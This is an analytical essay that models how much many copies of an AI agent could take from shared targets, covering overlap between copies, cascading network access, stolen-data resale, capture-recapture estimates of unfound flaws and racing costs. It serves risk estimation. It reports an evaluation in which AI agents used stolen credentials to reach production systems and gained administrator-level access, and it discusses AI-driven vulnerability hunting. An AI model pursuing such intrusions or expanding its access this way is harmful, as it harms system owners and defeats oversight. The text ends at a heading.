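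The agents competed for some things, even if they did not intend to. Heavy use of the shared server made it unavailable on July 4, during an earlier round of the same evaluation. Access could also end for everybody at once. On July 13 Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, and some found that their credentials no longer worked. They all depended on access that a defender could withdraw, and any of them could have attracted the defender's attention, even though using the credentials did not use them up. In an estimate, it is best to treat such access as non-rival until somebody revokes it and worthless afterwards.

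The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the investigators agreed with it to limit their work to seven questions. The main counts are less doubtful than the account of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did, and the point about information does not depend on motives.

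### Access that opens more targets

The attack also shows how one gain can increase what is available to take. User credentials let the agents reach Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained production credentials. By using these and exploiting further flaws, they gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of connected machines and a foothold in another. An estimate based only on what the first user accounts contained would have left out nearly all of this access.

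The important quantity is the average number of further targets that each success opens, *m*. If copies start with one target, the number they eventually reach is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …

That comes to 2 targets when *m* = 0.5, but passes a thousand after ten rounds when *m* = 2. Growth stops when no connected machines remain, so the ceiling is the value of the whole connected network. More copies may also reach that ceiling sooner, because they can follow many branches at once, while a lone copy follows only a few before somebody notices.

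To measure *m*, a tester can let a copy take over one machine in an isolated network and then count the other machines it can newly reach. Machines it could already attack from outside do not count, since they were in the pool from the start.

### Stolen data

Any number of copies can hold the same stolen customer list, but with most ways of turning it into money, one copy's gain leaves less for the others. Criminals tried several of these ways in 2025 after stealing personal data on nearly 70,000 customers of the exchange Coinbase. According to Arete's *Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Social Engineering Attacks*, they used the data to try to trick customers into giving up cryptocurrency, and also demanded $20 million from Coinbase for keeping the data secret and ending the attacks.

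If the fraud empties a customer's account, nobody can take that money again. The ransom is rival because the firm is paying for secrecy. If 50 copies hold the same list independently, paying one of them does not keep it secret, so the firm has little reason to pay any. Copies that could act as one seller would not have this problem.

Selling the list is similar. Suppose it would let fraudsters take at most $200,000 from the customers. A single seller might get a good part of that from one buyer who expects to be the only user. If 50 copies offer the same list, they undercut one another, and each buyer expects others to reach the customers first. The price may fall close to the cost of sending a file. However many times the copies sell the list, their combined revenue should not exceed $200,000, unless buyers overestimate what they can collect or have another use for the data. An estimate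 of the total take should include either the sellers' revenue or the money taken from customers, but not both, because buyers pay the sellers out of what they take from customers.

The harm can be much larger than any of these amounts. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that the theft could cost the company as much as $400 million. Arete gives a range of $180 million to $400 million, which is 9 to 20 times the ransom demand. A low resale price is therefore poor evidence that a leak did little damage. Each additional holder of the data may make the leak harder to contain, even if that holder earns almost nothing from it.

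### When the ceiling does not apply

Most real targets offer more than one class of gain, and each part of the gain needs its own limit. Suppose copies break into a small firm's file server. The server holds $10,000 in cryptocurrency, its spare processor time is worth $900 until somebody cleans the server, and its customer list would let fraudsters take at most $50,000. These limits don't depend on how many copies get in, so the copies together can take at most $60,900.

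If the server also stores the passwords to two similar servers, the limit rises from $60,900 to $182,700, because the copies can now reach all three. The limit has to include every machine the copies can reach from the first, so a tester who cannot tell which machines those are does not yet have one.

When each copy can gain separately from the same file, no balance on the server limits the total. Suppose the firm's confidential price list is worth $5,000 to each of its competitors, and 100 copies work for 100 different competitors. One copy would earn $5,000 from the file and all 100 would earn $500,000, so multiplying one copy's gain by the number of copies gives the correct total. That total is limited by the number of competitors and what they would pay, and in a crowded industry it could exceed the value of everything else on the server.

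## Estimating how often copies go after the same targets

The copies cannot take more than $2 million from the 200 accounts, however many of them use the exploit. How close they come to that limit depends on how often they try the same accounts. If the copies choose at random and ignore one another, the calculation needs only *s*, the share of the targets that one copy reaches. Each copy tries 4 of the 200 accounts, so *s* is 0.02.

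### Copies that choose at random

One copy misses a particular account with probability 1 − *s*, which is 98 percent. Two copies that choose independently both miss it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent, and *n* copies all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. On average, the share of the pool that they take is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Copies | Naive sum | Expected total take | What one more copy would add |
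|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $39,200 |
| 10 | $400,000 | $366,000 | $32,700 |
| 50 | $2 million | $1.27 million | $14,600 |
| 100 | $4 million | $1.73 million | $5,300 |
| 1,000 | $40 million | Almost $2 million | Practically nothing |

Fifty copies make 200 attempts in total, enough to empty every account if no two attempts target the same one. When the copies choose at random, they waste more than a third of those attempts on accounts that another copy has already emptied. At random, 114 copies would reach 90 percent of the accounts and 228 would reach 99 percent.

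Some targets are usually easier to find than others. If each copy has probability *p* of reaching a particular target, and the target holds *v* dollars, then *n* copies together take an average of *v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] from it. Adding these amounts for all targets gives the expected total. Suppose 20 of the 200 accounts are easy to find, and each copy spends two of its four attempts on those 20 and two on the other 180. Fifty copies then take about $970,000 instead of $1.27 million, because half their attempts go to a tenth of the accounts.

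Overlap between copies reduces the total they take by less when the most conspicuous targets are also the most valuable. In the more recent SCONE-bench results, two flaws account for nearly all the money, so copies that found only those two would still take close to the full amount. An estimate of overlap should therefore weight each target by its value, because only counting shared targets could greatly underestimate how much the copies would take.

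### Copies that choose alike

The formula no longer works when copies make the same choice for the same reason. Suppose 40 of 50 copies pick the same four accounts and the other 10 choose at random. The 40 together take $40,000, as much as one copy would take alone. The other 10 should reach about 18 percent of the remaining 196 accounts, which adds $359,000. The total is about $399,000, the same amount that 11 copies choosing at random would take on average.

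Agents running on one model sometimes agree to this degree. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to one another and divided up the ideas.

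If 60 percent of 50 copies picked the same four accounts, the same share as the agents that agreed on a name, the total would be about $691,000. But those agents lost nothing by sharing a name, whereas a copy that picks the same account as 29 others will probably get nothing. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and some will run on other companies' models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

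*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) treats ideas as a resource that loses value when many people use it. It compares short stories, advertising slogans and new uses for everyday objects from three models with those from people who had no AI help. On its main measure, each model's answers resembled one another more than the human answers did. Giving the model varied personalities, or raising the temperature (a setting that makes its output more random), could bring the similarity of its answers closer to the human level. Choosing a target is a different task, but an operator could vary the instructions in the same way.

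*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a search for flaws in the code of Linux, an operating system. The operator pointed each run to a different file so that the model would not keep finding the same flaw. Because this is such a small change, an insurer who measures heavy overlap under one set of instructions can't rely on that overlap to last. The operator may change the instructions the next day.

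### Copies that move on

Copies with the same preferences don't have to stop at the same four accounts. Anyone can easily look up a balance on a blockchain, so a copy that finds its first choice empty can go straight to the next. Fifty such copies would still make 200 successful attempts and empty the whole pool.

How far they recover depends on how long they take to recognise an empty target. Suppose the copies work down the same list one after another, and checking an empty account takes a twentieth as long as emptying a full one. The first copy empties four accounts. The second has to check those four first, which leaves it time to empty only three more. After 36 copies, 61 accounts are empty. The next copy would spend more than three-quarters of its time checking them and could not finish another theft, so the total stays at $610,000 however many copies follow.

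If copies tend to choose the same targets, they therefore take longer to approach the ceiling, but their final total is lower only if they run out of time. An upper bound should assume that copies recognise an empty target immediately, unless a test shows otherwise.

Agents do not always move on to different work by themselves. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Early on, the agents had hundreds of tests to pass, and each could work on a different failing one. Then they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, its kernel, which was a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents did not help. Carlini then changed the test so that an existing compiler handled most of the files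 and each agent dealt with problems in different ones, and the agents made progress again. The 200 separate accounts resemble the hundreds of tests more than the single kernel, so copies should get stuck less often.

### Why new finds become expensive

A copy has to find an unknown flaw before it can take anything through it, and some flaws are far harder to find than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with the number of machines searching. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see which ones make it fail.

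Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. One machine needed almost six hours to crash 166 programs in one set, while 512 machines would need less than a minute. But each additional new bug found in the same period required multiplying the number of machines, so exponentially more machines found only linearly more new bugs.

The formula for unequal targets explains why. If one input in a thousand triggers a bug, a search that tries many thousands of inputs will almost certainly find it, and later inputs that trigger it only find the same bug again. Suppose the easiest bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the second once in 2,000, the third once in 4,000 and so on. The search then needs about 16,000 inputs for a good chance of finding the fifth bug and about 512,000 for the tenth. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the search can be expected to find roughly one more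 bug.

If the targets of an exploit varied this much and held similar amounts, each doubling of the number of copies would add about the same sum to the total take. Going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 would add about as much as going from 50 to 100. The total would keep growing slowly long after the naive sum had become absurdly large. The 200 accounts, however, are all equally easy to find, so copies exhaust them much sooner. Böhme and Falk say their law does not hold in such a case.

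New finds could take even more computing power than Böhme and Falk estimated, because they simulated 512 machines by shortening the times recorded in single searches. This assumes that every machine learns what the others have found immediately and without extra computing. In a smaller trial with real parallel searches, 32 fuzzers that did not share their discoveries did little better than 32 that ignored feedback from the program. Those that shared did far better, though each new piece of code they reached still took exponentially more computing power.

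An AI agent can also read code and decide where to look, which a fuzzer cannot do. Its chance of finding a particular flaw can rise once the easy ones are gone, because it stops looking for those. The resources a fuzzer needs may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent needs.

### The 45-agent bug hunt

In the most direct test so far, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities while producing 27 million tokens. Agents running on a weaker model, Opus 4.8, found 41.

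The 45 agents found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which implies about 67 finds between the first quarter of the run and its midpoint, and 133 in the second half. If each doubling of effort had added the same number, as it did with the fuzzers, the second half would have added only 67. The steady rate is evidence against early saturation. An insurer who had assumed that finds would level off within the first few million tokens would have set the bound far too low.

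The agents could keep finding flaws at a steady rate partly because they could search in other places. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and found about half of the 266 flaws outside the projects' core directories. The steady rate doesn't show where the total would have levelled off, because any saturation curve is nearly straight at the start. In the example of the accounts, the first ten copies still take 91 percent of their naive sum.

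The experiment also kept the number of agents at 45 and let them run for longer. This differs from adding agents, because agents late in a long run can read what the others have already posted. A thousand copies that start at once and share nothing might repeat one another much more. Repeating the hunt with 10, 45 and 200 agents and the same total number of tokens would help to separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of running them for longer.

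Independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities, 12 of which were also among the 266. But they used only 6.5 million tokens, and the researchers assigned each of them a section of the core code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per vulnerability within that code. The low count therefore doesn't show that independent agents interfered with one another, since their instructions had already separated them.

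### Running the same search again

When agents are given a fixed list of flaws, repeat runs soon stop adding many new successes. *Patch-to-PoC (2026)* tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. One setup reproduced 56 in its first run and 52 in an identical second run. The two runs had 45 flaws in common and covered 63 in total. A third attempt at the remaining cases added one, and further attempts added none.

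If each run had succeeded on flaws at random, two runs would have covered about 79 and three about 90. Together the runs covered only 64 because success depended mainly on the flaw. The agent could handle some flaws reliably, had a fair chance with others and could not handle 36 at all. Extra copies help only with the flaws an agent has a fair chance of handling, and there were few of those here. In the 45-agent hunt, agents that got stuck could look for other flaws, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

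Other studies find less agreement between runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom? (2026)* ran several models twice on the same real software and counted only confirmed security flaws. Of all the flaws found across a model's two runs, between 35 and 83 percent appeared in both. If both runs find the same number of flaws, the second adds between 9 and 48 percent to the first run's total. Copies of one model may therefore overlap almost completely or only moderately, depending on the model.

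*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection (2026)* reports that no model gave consistent results in three identical attempts to find known flaws. Gemini came close, but the paper compares the consistency of the others to a coin flip. With such models, a flaw found in one run might not be found in the next, and a second copy could find many that the first missed.

Some of the disagreement comes from reports that may not describe real flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five Claude configurations scan ten small web applications five times each. Their reference list of flaws came from a conventional code scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. In 134 of the 158 cases where a configuration found a flaw on that list, it found the flaw in all five runs. Of the 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs.

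The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Tal and colleagues counted a reference flaw as found if the model named the right type of flaw, but counted other reports as the same only if the file and line also matched. Runs can also agree on a flaw that doesn't exist. All 25 runs on one application reported a way to insert commands into a database query, in a function that never contacts a database. Fifty copies that tried to exploit such a flaw would all fail, so tests of overlap should count only findings that a copy can turn into a gain.

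SCONE-bench avoids this problem because an attempt counts only if the agent's balance rises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each searched 2,849 contracts and found the same two flaws. Two random picks of two contracts would match about once in four million tries, so the models' agreement wasn't luck. But those two may have been the only flaws within their reach, in which case any two capable searchers would have agreed.

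A rescuer and a thief also reached those two contracts independently, so copies may lose targets to people and to other companies' models as well as to one another. Ignoring outsiders overstates how much the copies take, which is acceptable in an upper bound.

The falling benefit of repeat attempts on SCONE-bench is also evidence about overlap. Xiao and colleagues think newer models need fewer tries to find the best approach. If so, one copy of a better model takes more on its own, but each further copy adds less on the same contracts. The copies' total take could still be larger, because a better model may succeed on more contracts.

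### Duplicate bug reports

Linux kernel maintainers have seen outside researchers who use AI tools find many of the same bugs. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) also quotes his warning that when one person finds a bug with AI, somebody else has probably found it too. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find such a bug on the same day.

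Private reporting makes the problem worse. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers had been separately sending the same bugs to a private mailing list, and that the new rules require public reports of bugs found with AI. Researchers who can't see one another's reports are like copies that can't tell which targets are empty. Public reports let researchers see which bugs have already been found and move on to others.

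wtarreau (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, describes the change from the perspective of the people who read the list. They received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by March 2026. Most of the recent ones were correct, and duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrived daily. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who signs his messages greg k-h (2026), adds that different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

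These figures allow a rough test of whether researchers choose at random. Suppose seven reports arrive each day, and each could repeat any of the 35 from the previous five days. Researchers picking at random from 245 equally likely flaws would produce about one duplicate a day, while those picking from 2,000 would produce about one every eight days.

TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Random choice from a pool of that size would produce duplicates less often than daily, so the researchers do seem to converge on the same flaws. The comparison is loose, because many of the flaws fixed in a release may never have been on the private list. The fourfold rise matters more for a bound, because the total kept growing despite heavy duplication. An insurer who looked only at the duplicates might have concluded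 that the kernel had almost no flaws left to find.

The kernel may contain many more flaws of familiar kinds. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that searched the kernel for 135 known patterns of unsafe code. The search flagged 22,568 places, and reviewers who checked 400 of them confirmed 246 as real vulnerabilities. When the same weakness appears in many places, copies can spread out more, as long as they look beyond the first example.

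Overlap also costs money when only the first finder gets paid. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, every team used AI models in some part of its work. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports four collisions in thirteen attempts on three products, Codex, Claude Code and Megatron Bridge. A collision means that a team used a bug already known or shown earlier in the contest. Most of the bugs in Codex counted as unique although they were similar. Identical copies might collide more often than these human teams, which had different tools and a reason to look for bugs their rivals would miss.

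Platforms that pay for reports of flaws in cryptocurrency software would be a better source, because their targets hold money. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, reports that submissions to one such platform, Immunefi, rose 136 percent in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier. Immunefi has introduced a tool that warns researchers of duplicates before they submit. Immunefi's records could show how often researchers find the same flaw and how much money each flaw exposes, but the article doesn't give a duplication rate.

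### Estimating what the copies have not yet found

The overlap between two searches also indicates how much both of them missed. Biologists use this idea to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish. The method, called capture–recapture, gives

estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number in both catches.

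The published figures from Anthropic's bug hunt are enough for a rough version of this calculation, which Anthropic does not make itself. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities in the core code. The group found 266 vulnerabilities overall, about half of them (133) in the core code. Both searches found 12 of the same core-code vulnerabilities. The estimated total in the core code is therefore 21 × 133 ÷ 12, or about 233. The two searches together found 142 of these, which leaves about 91 that neither found.

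The estimate rests on only 12 shared finds, so sampling error alone means the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 170 to 375. The estimate also applies only to the core code, because the independent agents never searched the rest of the 15 projects.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 easy flaws, which each search finds with probability 80 percent, and 100 hard ones, which each search finds with probability 10 percent. On average, each search finds 90 flaws, and two searches have 65 in common. The formula then estimates about 125 flaws when there are 200. Both searches find most of the easy flaws, so the overlap is large and the pool looks nearly exhausted.

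The estimate can also come out too high if the two searches favor different kinds of flaw and so share few finds. This may have happened to some extent in the bug hunt, where one group chose where to look and the other searched assigned sections. The opposite bias, from easy flaws, is probably stronger, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

The runs on 100 known kernel flaws can be used to check the formula because the total was known. The first two runs give an estimate of 56 × 52 ÷ 45, or about 65. The agent eventually reproduced 64, so the estimate was very close to the number it could reproduce, but did not include the other 36 flaws. Capture–recapture is therefore better suited to estimating how many flaws copies of one model can find than how many exist. A stronger model, or the same model with better tools, needs a new estimate.

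There may be no fixed number of flaws to count. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that no general method can list every vulnerability in a program, and that the supply is practically unlimited. If so, a low count of remaining flaws is no reason to expect the copies to run out of ways to reach the money. The total take would still be capped where the gain is rival, since a thousand ways into the same $10,000 account still reach only $10,000.

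## Counting what copies spend racing each other

When several copies can empty the same account, only the first to arrive gets the money, so each has a reason to pay for speed through higher processing fees, faster connections or many repeated attempts. The copies that lose have often spent their money anyway. This spending doesn't change the total take, because one copy still empties the account, but it can reduce the net take to almost nothing.

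### A contest for one account

Economists often model such races with a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980. In a Tullock contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets a refund. A copy that spends $100 while its rivals spend $300 in total wins a quarter of the time.

Suppose the prize is *V*, one copy spends *x*, and its rivals together spend *S*. The copy's average profit is

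*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *S*) − *x*.

Spending another dollar makes sense as long as it raises the copy's average winnings by more than a dollar. The best amount is therefore the one at which the next dollar would bring in exactly a dollar:

*V* × *S* ÷ (*x* + *S*)² = 1.

If *N* identical copies all choose this way, they spend the same amount, so *S* is (*N* − 1) × *x* and the total is *N* × *x*. Solving for *x* gives

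*x* = (*N* − 1) × *V* ÷ *N*².

Together the copies spend *V* × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* and keep *V* ÷ *N*.

If 1,000 copies spread out evenly, 20 of them compete for each $10,000 account. Each spends $475 for a one-in-twenty chance of winning it, which is worth $500 on average. Together the 20 copies spend $9,500 and keep $500, an average of $25 each. No copy can do better by changing only its own spending. If one spent $600 while the other 19 still spent $475 each, it would win about 6.2 percent of the time and keep about $23 on average. It would also keep about $23 if it spent $350.

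| Copies after one $10,000 account | Each spends | All spend | They keep together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 | $475 | $9,500 | $500 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $100 |

Even a few copies competing for the same prize would spend most of its value racing each other. Across all 200 accounts, 1,000 copies would spend $1.9 million racing to take $2 million.

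Racing also makes adding copies less profitable. Without racing, adding copies at $1,000 each stays profitable until there are 2,000. With racing, each of 1,000 copies would keep $25 in each of its four contests, or $100 in total, and lose $900 after running costs. Operators would stop at about 316 copies, or roughly six per account. Each copy would then keep about $250 per contest, or $1,000 in total, which just covers its running cost. In both cases the operators spend about $2 million to take $2 million, but with racing most of that pays for speed rather than more copies.

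### When copies keep more of the prize

The $475 depends on the assumptions that the copies know how much the account holds, have equal ability, choose their spending independently, and lose what they spend whether or not they win. Another assumption is that spending improves a copy's chance of winning.

If speed costs nothing, or if chance alone decides who arrives first, the 20 copies spend nothing on racing and together keep the full $10,000. For cases between pure chance and the basic contest, economists raise each contestant's spending to a power *r*, between 0 and 1, before calculating its share. Each copy then spends *r* times as much as in the basic contest. At *r* = 0.5, each copy spends $237.50, and the 20 copies together keep $5,250.

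The copies also spend little if one of them is always first, perhaps because it runs on a computer next to the exchange's. Once the others learn that they can't win, they have no reason to pay for speed, and the leader keeps almost all of the $10,000.

The result is very different in an auction where the highest bidder wins and only the winner pays. Two identical copies are enough to push the winning bid close to $10,000, because either would rather pay $9,900 than get nothing. This leaves the winner with almost no profit.

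*N* may also be much smaller than the number of copies. Sarenche and Liu (2026) point out in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* that a bidder in a Tullock-style contest gains nothing by splitting one bid among several identities, because the parts together count the same as a single bid. If one operator directs all 20 copies, it can send just one to each account and avoid the race. An upper bound on the net take should therefore not subtract racing costs unless there is good evidence that the copies compete.

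### What arbitrage bots pay to go first

Blockchains provide some of the best evidence on racing costs, because they record the winners' fees and many of the losers' failed attempts. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian and colleagues documented bots that bid against one another on the Ethereum blockchain by offering higher transaction fees. They called these contests priority gas auctions, after gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work. The profit available from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV, and traders who look for it are called searchers.

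Searchers on Ethereum now also bid in sealed auctions run by block builders, the firms that assemble transactions into blocks. Sarenche and Liu analysed 577,264 successful arbitrage trades from 2023. The trades brought in $37.79 million, and the searchers kept $8.88 million, or 23 percent. They spent the rest on fees and on bids to get their trades into a block.

The share searchers kept varied greatly with the kind of trading. The dollar amounts and shares below are calculated from the percentages that Sarenche and Liu report.

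| Type of trading contract | Contracts | Revenue | Profit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few trades, high average profit | 74 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | 76% |
| Very many trades | 88 | $28.8 million | $6.5 million | 23% |
| All others | 693 | $7.3 million | $1.1 million | 15% |

Sarenche and Liu think the first group probably faces much less competition. Part of the difference arises because they chose that group for its high profit per trade. But skill also seems to matter within the groups. Among the contracts with very many trades, the most profitable kept a median of 18 percent of their revenue, while the least profitable kept about 1 percent. Copies of one model would have fewer differences in skill to protect their profits, so if they really competed, I would expect them to keep a smaller share than these searchers did.

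These figures leave out what unsuccessful bidders spent, so searchers as a group kept less than 23 percent. But some of the fees only covered processing the trade, and a searcher without rivals would have paid those too.

A builder can also demand a large share when only one copy bids. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) models a builder who sees the winning transaction and can reproduce it. If the builder could capture 90 percent of a $10,000 gain this way, the copy would have to offer $9,000 to make reproducing the transaction unprofitable. It might risk a lower bid if it trusted the builder. A high payment to a builder therefore doesn't prove that many searchers were competing.

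Some payments also stay within the operator's own business. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) examines trades that exploit price gaps between blockchain exchanges and conventional ones. Two large searchers, SCP and Wintermute, kept only 10 to 15 percent of their revenue and passed nearly 90 percent to builders that belonged to the same businesses. Counting that money as spent would greatly understate the net take, so an insurer should subtract only what leaves the operator's whole business.

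### Failed attempts on cheap networks

On networks with very low fees, many searchers send huge numbers of transactions and hope that one arrives at the right moment. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes one searcher's bot on Base, one such network built on top of Ethereum. A typical transaction checks prices on dozens of exchanges and stops because no trade is worthwhile. The bot made about 350 failed attempts for each success and used about 132 million units of gas per successful trade, while a simple arbitrage trade can use as little as 200,000.

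The successful trade that Flashbots examined earned $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. Such small profits can pay for so many failures only because each failure costs the bot almost nothing. On OP Mainnet, a similar network, spam bots used about 57 percent of the gas but paid only about 9 percent of the fees. Flashbots develops auctions meant to replace this kind of competition, so it has an interest in showing that the waste is large, but other researchers have also found a lot of waste.

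In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) counted 21.4 million successful arbitrage trades on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 985.6 million failed attempts by the same bots, or 46 failures per success. The failures used 20.9 percent of the network's gas, while the successful trades used 1.3 percent. Öz works at Flashbots, so this is not a fully independent check.

Estimates for other periods vary. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* attributes 51 percent of the gas on Base in the first quarter of 2025 to arbitrage that starts and ends with the same token, a figure that includes successful trades. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts spam at about a quarter of the gas on Base throughout 2025. The lower figures partly reflect a real decline, since Wu and Öz found that the share fell during the year.

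Some of these failures would happen without any racing, because a lone bot that scans many exchanges for a trade would usually find no price gap to exploit. Scanning bots made only 23 percent of the successful trades but 95 percent of the failed attempts, failing about 192 times per success. Bots that chose their trade before sending a transaction failed only about three times per success. To measure the cost of racing, a tester would have to run one copy alone, then many together, and compare the spending per success.

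A change on Base in July 2025 offers a rough test of the Tullock contest. The network began fixing the order of transactions every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds, which put bots with long scans at a disadvantage. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before and after the change and found that the number of active scanning bots fell from 782 to 157. Their failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the remaining bots each made over four times as many per week.

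The formula predicts something similar. With hundreds of contestants, total spending is close to the whole prize, so removing most of them hardly changes the total, and each remaining contestant spends more. But this is weak support for the model, because Wu and Öz count attempts instead of dollars, the bots that left were different from those that stayed, and the 782 bots did not all compete for every trade.

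Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, looked at individual opportunities on Base and found far less crowding. In August 2025, 78 percent of the opportunities attracted only one of the competitive searchers they studied. In contested cases, the median loser paid 15 percent as much in fees as the winner. Fees on losers' failed attempts made up 11.4 percent of all fees in those cases.

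The contests on Base therefore fall between an auction where only the winner pays and a contest where everyone pays. If 20 copies competed for each account and each of the 19 losers paid 0.15 times the winner's fee, the losers together would pay nearly three times as much as the winner. A racing cost measured on Base would therefore be too low for 20 copies.

The same change lowered the fees that competitive searchers paid. Compared with similar accounts that did not compete, they paid 59 percent less than their earlier average. They did not necessarily keep more profit, because shorter auctions also leave less time for large price gaps to build up. Anchuri and colleagues warn that the two groups might have changed differently even without the new rules, and a stricter selection of searchers gave a smaller fall. Still, the result suggests that an estimate of racing costs can become outdated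 when a network changes its rules, even if the copies and their targets stay the same.

### Races between stock-market traders

Competition does not necessarily reduce the amount that traders take from each arbitrage opportunity, even though they close the price gap almost immediately once enough of them watch for it.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares two investments that track the S&P 500 index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moves, the other briefly lags, creating an opportunity for arbitrage. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from each one stayed roughly constant.

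The fastest trader collected about the same amount after 7 milliseconds as an earlier winner had after 97, and each new price movement created another gap. Competition mainly raised the speed a trader needed to win rather than removing the opportunity, and firms kept paying for faster equipment and connections. An insurer who sees copies closing price gaps sooner should therefore not assume that they take less in total.

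Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed orders missing from ordinary trading data, so they could also see who lost. For each large British company they studied, a race took place about once a minute, and the most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price step, but races made up about a fifth of all trading volume.

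The top six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins and losses, so there were few serious contestants even though the races were frequent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by about 17 percent. Traders who post prices lose money when a faster trader reaches an outdated price, so they offer everyone slightly worse prices to make up for it.

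Budish, Cramton and Shim propose stopping the race by having the exchange collect orders over a short interval and then process them together at a single price. A trader who arrived a microsecond earlier would rarely gain anything, so traders would compete on price rather than speed.

Changing how often a market trades can also reduce arbitrage profit. Anchuri and colleagues cite measurements by Fritsch and Canidio in which arbitrage losses fell by 20 to 70 percent when the time between blocks dropped from 12 seconds to 100 milliseconds. Prices have less time to drift apart between blocks. This is compatible with the evidence from Chicago and New York, because there the traders became faster but the markets kept trading continuously.

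### Prediction markets and traders that share a model

Prediction markets offer a similar arbitrage. They sell shares that pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs. If a "yes" share costs 52 cents and the matching "no" share costs 45 cents, a bot can buy both for 97 cents. One of them must pay $1, so the bot gains 3 cents before fees. Once it has bought all the shares on offer at those prices, the next bot can't make the same trade.

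*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. This shows that the opportunity is worth racing for, but I would use the estimate only to judge how much money there was to compete for, because it comes from completed trades and leaves out what slower bots spent trying to make them. It also doesn't show how many of the traders used AI, or whether any shared a model.

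The argument is still mostly theoretical for agents that share a model. Noguer i Alonso measures crowding by how much one trader's strategy helps to describe another's. By that measure, copies of one model with the same data and instructions would be extremely crowded. If they all notice the same price gap at once, only speed, fees or luck can decide which of them profits, because none has better judgement than the others. The theory also includes an arms race in computing power, where traders have to keep spending more just to maintain their position.

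Anthropic found that similar agents often make the same choices, which suggests that copies of one model may spend more racing each other for the same trades, but those agents were not trading. A direct test could run 50 copies of one model in a simulated market, then run 50 agents on different models in the same market. If sharing a model matters, the copies should trade at the same moments more often and spend more per dollar gained. The test should charge realistic fees, because agents that can send orders for free have no reason to limit how many they send.

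### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

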